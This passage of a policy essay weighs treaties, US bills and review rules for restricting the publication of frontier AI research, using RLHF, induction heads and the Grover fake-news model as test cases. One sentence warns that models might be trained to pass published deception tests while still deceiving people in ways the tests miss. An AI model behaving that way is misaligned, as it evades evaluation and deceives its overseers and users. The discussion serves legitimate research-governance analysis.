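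The other precedent, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, applies only to inventors who seek patents. An AI company can publish a method or keep it as a trade secret without seeking a patent, so the Act is a poor model for requiring researchers to submit all their results for review. The orders against George Davida and Adi Shamir also came too late to keep their work secret.

Scher and colleagues also cite the arms-export rules, which they believe held back private development and use of cryptography until 1996. That overstates their effect, since RSA and hundreds of commercial encryption products appeared while the rules were in force. The rules mainly restricted what American companies could sell abroad.

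Mark and Scher expect American courts to treat the classification of AI research as a prior restraint, which the government could defend only by proving a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

### The main objections

A ban might leave research to whoever was willing to cheat. Scher and colleagues reply that intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret effort. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. They admit that a few people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. A similarly small group at GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret for more than two decades.

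Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If so, people would make fewer discoveries, but any made in secret would stay secret longer. In the earlier model of how long secrets last, a discovery stays secret for about five months on average when 50 outside teams work in the field, and for 14 years when only one does. A successful ban could therefore give anyone who secretly broke it a much longer lead.

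**Countries that stay out.** MIRI's researchers accept that a few countries cannot do this alone. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A joint pause with China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. Their draft agreement therefore gives members access to AI chips and denies it to outsiders. It allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against a country that tries to build superintelligence. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large AI clusters. Sanctions may still fail, as they did when North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

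Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, are more optimistic about slowing American companies first. They argue that this would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal. Chinese companies probably do get some methods this way, but DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have also developed many of their own. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries that a country that paused could resume in a worse position, and complains that nobody has explained how deliberately slowing AI would work. The MIRI texts propose specific limits and inspections, which partly address that complaint, though some of the necessary technology does not yet exist.

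The treaty would also prevent useful research. Scher and colleagues hope to limit the damage by protecting work on particular applications, and they expect negligible harm outside AI. Within AI, they admit that the restrictions might have to be "somewhat broad". A method that halves the cost of training a dangerous model would often halve the cost of training a harmless one too, and the benefits would be lost for as long as the ban lasted, which they think could be decades.

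The treaty would concentrate power in two governments, which would control the rules. Inspectors would interview researchers, monitor their jobs and perhaps read the files on their computers. Scher acknowledges that officials could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The draft suggests narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards, and argues that the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and obey its owners. If it is far off, the treaty would create a dangerous surveillance system to prevent a concentration of power that was not imminent.

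### The bills in Congress

The frontier-AI bills before Congress in late 2026 are much narrower. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious ones. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of the provisions it describes would require researchers to submit papers for review or forbid them to publish.

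| Bill | Main requirement | Closest it comes to research |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies test models against safety standards | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing a model |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Control over the finished model |
| FRONTIER Act | An evaluation system, without binding federal safety standards | Independent checks on developers |

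Several of the bills' requirements would make companies disclose more. In their outline of the SAFE AI Act, the sponsors promise incident reports and greater transparency (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists independent audits and model cards, which describe a model and its tests, among the requirements of the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

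That version would also not have covered many of the people who publish training methods. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it applied to developers that had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Few university groups could afford that much computation, and DeepSeek, which published its method for training R1, used only about a twenty-fifth of that amount for the model.

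In the Senate, Bernie Sanders wants to go further and ban superintelligence. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect that proposal or two others on AI safety to move forward.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to MIRI's aims. Hashim and colleagues think it would let the regulator ban fully automated AI research, and its power over "inputs" might extend to training methods. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and limiting how a company uses a method would not stop the company from describing it. A developer that could not get permission to release a model could still publish a paper explaining how to train one.

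## Can reviewers stop capability advances and let safety research through?

Anyone who wants to restrict capability research without harming safety research needs a way to tell them apart, much as George Davida's opponents needed a way to separate basic from applied cryptography in 1981. A reviewer could judge a paper by its author's purpose, how much its methods measurably improve AI models, whether publishing it would help defenders more than attackers, or how much detail it reveals. Three real works show how well each rule might have worked.

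### Three test cases

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to train an AI system on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a backflip. A person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A program learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score:

```
chance that the person prefers clip A = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))
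```

Here a and b are the scores of the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the program predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time, and it adjusts the scores if the person keeps choosing B. Meanwhile, the AI system practises getting high scores. It needed human feedback on less than 1% of its actions, and a simulated robot learned a backflip from about an hour of human time. OpenAI later used this technique, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train ChatGPT.

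The next case comes from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text, they help the model predict "Lovelace" after a later "Ada".

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) turned this skill into a test for state space models, alternatives to the Transformer that keep a running record of a text and so need less computation to process long texts. Two existing designs scored 36% and 7%. The researchers then designed a new layer, H3, which scored 100%. It keeps the previous token, uses it to select what to store, and outputs the stored token when a match appears.

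A team at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to write fake news, because they thought defenders should study what an attacker might do. According to Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), the team published the research with its code, gave the larger versions of the model to researchers who asked by email, and released them to everyone several months later.

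| Rule | Human preferences | Induction heads | Grover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's purpose | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Measured gain | Unclear | Publish, but stop H3 | Publish |
| Help to defenders or attackers | Unclear | Unclear | Probably withhold the model |
| Level of detail | Little to remove | Little to remove | Publish the paper, withhold the model |

### The author's purpose

All three works had a safety purpose, so a reviewer who judged by purpose would probably have approved them. But Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for their research in their introduction. They wanted to address the concern that an AI system's objectives might not match human values, and they noted that handling poorly defined goals would greatly expand what reinforcement learning could do.

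Sometimes a paper's safety purpose and its capability gain are the same thing. In *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a questionnaire asked how the work would improve safety more than general capabilities. The researchers answered that they hoped to "increase the capabilities of RLHF" so that it would work better on tasks that are hard to specify, such as alignment research. This honest answer would not give a reviewer much help in deciding whether to restrict the paper.

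A reviewer would also have to decide whether to judge the purpose of research by the team's intentions or the company's incentives. In the comments on a 2023 forum essay, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one person argued that Anthropic's interpretability team was not trying to advance capabilities. Another thought that a company's incentives were a better guide, and expected the team to feel pressure to produce findings that excited colleagues building more capable models.

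Researchers with good intentions also can't control what other people do with their methods. *Position* (2026) warns that people could use AI alignment methods for censorship. It still opposes halting alignment research, because models without safeguards can harm their users and make crimes easier to commit.

An exemption for safety research would also be easy to exploit. A company could add a few paragraphs about safety to a paper on a better optimizer and claim the exemption.

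### Measured gains in capability

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a stricter approach in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They wanted researchers to report "capabilities externalities", meaning improvements in general ability that are a side effect of safety work. They argued that a project should improve the balance between safety and capability or, more cautiously, avoid general capability gains altogether. Training a model to give more correct answers makes it more capable, for example, so they preferred work on honesty and on calibration, which means matching a model's confidence to how often it is right.

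*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether common safety tests measure anything different from capability. It combined the results of 12 general tests into one capability score for each chat model and compared it with the models' safety scores. MT-Bench, a test of how well a model's answers suit human preferences, had a 79% correlation with capability, higher than the general tests' average correlation with one another (67.5%). The paper also found it hard to predict which safety tests would be independent of capability, so a reviewer could not safely rely on intuition.

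This evidence is about tests, but a reviewer has to judge papers. The obvious method is to train one model with the new technique and one without it, then compare them. In 2017, this would have given a confusing answer for learning from human preferences. On tasks that already had a well-defined score, Christiano and colleagues aimed only to do nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, although they did better on some. For new behaviours such as the backflip, it was unclear how to write a suitable score by hand, so there was no obvious standard of comparison.

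People still disagreed about RLHF's effect six years later. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thought others would have developed RLHF anyway, and that training on examples of good conversations instead would have made ChatGPT about as successful.

A critic commenting on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as roughly $10 billion of investment, mostly because of RLHF. By the end of the exchange, Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while the critic thought its release had brought advanced AI forward by eight to sixteen weeks. Their ranges did not overlap, even though ChatGPT was already on sale and both knew its history.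 A reviewer in 2017 would have had to estimate the effect of RLHF from results in video games and simulated robots alone.

The measured-gain rule would have let the research on induction heads through, because that research explained existing models without improving them, and would have stopped *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. Fu and colleagues measured their gains in perplexity. This is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. H3 scored 21.0, compared with 24.0 and 24.9 for the older state space designs and 20.6 for a Transformer. A hybrid of H3 and two Transformer-style layers scored 19.6, and such hybrids could generate text 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer.

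However, a hybrid that used one of the older designs scored 19.8, so most of the H3 hybrid's advantage in perplexity over the Transformer did not depend on the layer that induction heads had inspired. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concluded that H3 and a related design would probably not speed up AI much, but took the case as a reason to be more careful about publishing interpretability research.

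Stopping only the second paper would also achieve little if the first was already public, because a company could make the same connection privately. One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* described safety and capability research as "all one tech tree". In this view, people often discover what an insight is useful for only years later.

Interpretability researchers also face calls to produce more practical results. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want the field to judge work by what it enables people to do, which includes both removing unsafe behaviour and finding better model designs with less trial and error. They cite a robotics study that identified harmful training examples and got the best results to date with a third of the data. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses signals from inside a model as a reward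 for making factually correct claims. Under a strict limit on capability gains, reviewers could block some of the most useful safety research while approving papers that nobody can apply.

The rule could also miss dangers. Grover's potential for harm came from one particular use, which a score for general ability would barely reflect.

### Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe compare what a publication adds for attackers with what it adds for defenders. Attackers gain little from a paper if they could have found the idea themselves, or if they lack the skill to use it. Those in between, in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, gain the most. One simple measure of a group's gain is the chance that it could use the paper multiplied by the chance that it would not otherwise have the idea.

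| Possible attacker | Could use the paper | Would not otherwise have the idea | Gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Skilled criminal group | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Intelligence agency | 99% | 10% | 10% |

Defenders benefit from a paper if it tells them something new, a good defence exists, and they can spread that defence at a reasonable cost. Flaws in ordinary software often meet these conditions. Programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks, and an automatic update can deliver the repair to millions of computers. Attackers may well find the flaw even if nobody publishes it. Researchers therefore usually warn the software's maker privately and publish the flaw after the maker has had time to respond.

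Physical locks are much harder to repair. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the flaw in the Clipper Chip, showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. A flaw in a widely used cipher is somewhere in between, because users can replace the cipher by updating their software, but this may take years.

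Shevlane and Dafoe think many AI risks are more like the locks, because AI often exploits social habits. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change this. A program might detect fake voices, but a company using it would have to monitor its employees' calls and deal with false alarms.

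Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When Grover's creators removed the articles their detector recognised, the detector did worse on the rest, unless they trained it on many new examples.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They deliberately leave out publication's other benefits, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of AI companies, so their conclusion is not a general case for secrecy.

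They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a sensible question for someone writing a rule for everyone. An author acting alone has more reason to consider what others will do, since two students published a similar model even though OpenAI had withheld GPT-2.

For Grover, this approach fairly clearly favours publishing the research and limiting access to the model. An intelligence agency could probably build its own version, and so could a large platform such as Facebook, which would have to defend against it. Smaller groups of propagandists would gain more from a finished model.

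The approach is less useful for RLHF and induction heads because Shevlane and Dafoe focus on deliberate misuse. They suggest extending the approach to accidents by treating careless users as attackers. But with a general training method, the same AI company might be both the careless user and the defender who has to make the system safe.

### How much detail to release

A paper can contain an idea, code, data and a trained model, and these help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the idea is most useful to experts who could almost have discovered it themselves. Code is more useful to people with less skill, and a trained model to people who cannot afford to train one.

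Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed a ladder with four levels of disclosure in July 2026.

| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, methods of evaluation, overall results and, where the law allows, data |
| L1: public with redactions | Public material without sensitive prompts, model weights or details of attacks, plus a record of the reasons |
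| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted people who try to reproduce the work or break it |
| L3: delayed release | An immediate notice that they are holding something back and why, followed by the material once the risk falls or a defence exists |

The ladder is meant to let outsiders check a safety claim without giving them everything they need to copy the work. Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish their trial plans and data on side effects but not how to manufacture the drug.

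Grover's creators similarly moved from sharing the larger models on request (L2) to releasing them publicly (L0). The ladder would also suit a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The developer could publish the score and a general description, and show the questions and answers only to vetted researchers.

Some safety tests need secrecy for another reason. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* warns that developers might train their models to pass any published test for deception. The models could then pass it and still deceive people in ways the test does not cover.

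But the ladder doesn't help much when the sensitive part is the idea itself. The method for learning from human preferences is a short formula and an explanation of how to use it, so removing them would leave nothing to publish. Authors could still choose who reads the idea first. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* recommends sending work with high potential to advance capabilities to a small trusted group, and publishing work with low potential widely.

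Restricting publication hinders safety research. Newcomers and researchers without good connections may never see the work, and academics need publications for their careers. One contributor to the discussion compared interpretability tools to PyTorch, which improved because thousands of people used it, complained about it and made small changes. The contributor would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could easily look inside their models.

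### One mistake in twenty

A reviewer with a good rule will still make mistakes, and these matter more when sensitive papers are rare. Suppose AI researchers submit 50,000 papers a year, 0.1% of them are sensitive, and a reviewer correctly judges 95% of sensitive papers and 95% of harmless ones.

| | Sensitive papers | Harmless papers |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 50 | 49,950 |
| Stopped | About 48 | About 2,500 |
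| Published | 2 or 3 | About 47,450 |

Only about one in 54 papers that the reviewer stops is sensitive. Stopping them all is reasonable only if publishing one sensitive paper would do more harm than stopping 53 harmless ones. That could be true if the reviewer delays papers for a week, but a permanent ban is much harder to justify. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure, since someone who approved every paper without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time.

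Reviewers could wrongly stop safety papers more often than others, because safety research often discusses deception, hacking and ways around safeguards. Suppose 2,000 of the harmless papers are about safety, and the reviewer wrongly stops a quarter of them instead of one in twenty. That would block 500 safety papers, or 17% of all wrongly stopped papers, although safety research accounts for only 4% of submissions. Scher acknowledges that even well-meaning officials could damage research that the rules permit.

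Fewer harmless papers would be stopped if a second reviewer had to agree. If the two reviewers made mistakes independently, they would still catch 45 of the 50 sensitive papers and would wrongly stop only about 125 harmless ones. In practice, both would probably follow the same guidance and misjudge many of the same papers.

The NSA had a much easier job because cryptography was a small field. With about 90 papers a year, the same 5% error rate would have affected four or five papers, and their authors could have published them anyway.

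Nobody knows whether real reviewers would be right 95% of the time. To find out, officials could have independent experts review a random sample of approved and rejected papers. Without this check, officials might count every rejected paper as a success.

### Rules that would protect safety research

Officials could avoid most wrongful rejections by reviewing fewer papers. Suppose they reviewed only papers on a narrow list of subjects, which covered 1,000 papers a year, including 40 of the 50 sensitive ones. A single reviewer with the same accuracy would catch 38 of these and wrongly stop 48 harmless papers. Twelve sensitive papers would get through instead of two or three, but so would about 2,450 more harmless ones.

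To be that narrow, the list would have to name specific results or materials, such as working instructions for getting past a safeguard. An entry for "reinforcement learning" would cover far too much. Officials would also have to accept that the list would omit unexpected breakthroughs.

Reviewers should have a deadline, and authors should be free to publish if they hear nothing by then. Cipher Deavours waited three months for the NSA's reply about his Enigma paper. The National Science Foundation's grant clause and the Corson report both allowed 60 days. That is nearly half the time between the preview of o1 and the publication of DeepSeek's training method. A safety paper about a flaw in a new AI model may be of little use unless reviewers answer within two weeks.

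Reviewers should also give written reasons. Under Navaie's proposal, a committee that includes the lead researcher and an independent safety reviewer has to record five things before it approves a restriction:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how likely this is and how much harm it would do;
3. whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the risk enough;
4. which level of the ladder applies;
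5. when, or under what conditions, the committee will reconsider.

The members sign a public log describing the kind of material they withhold. Navaie's main concern is that researchers might use danger as an excuse to hide material that others need to check their claims. A government reviewer is tempted instead to reject anything that could later cause embarrassment. Requiring people to sign their names to specific reasons should discourage both.

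If someone challenges a restriction, Navaie proposes that a new committee review it, and that at least half the committee's members be people who took no part in the original decision. If the American government made review compulsory, authors would probably also need a prompt court hearing.

Vetted researchers need access to restricted work so that they can test it. Outside checking already seems rare, and secrecy would make it harder. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though one person's reading of ten papers is only preliminary evidence. Officials should grant access based on researchers' skill and their record of handling sensitive material, not their citizenship.

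Restrictions should also expire automatically unless a reviewer makes a new case for them. In 1980 the NSA still had secrecy orders in force on cryptographic inventions from the 1930s. Navaie requires a committee to set a date or condition for reconsidering a restriction, but the committee could reconsider and change nothing. With an expiry date, it would have to act to keep the restriction. A one-year limit would give up little protection for a training method that a rival would take six months on average to rediscover.
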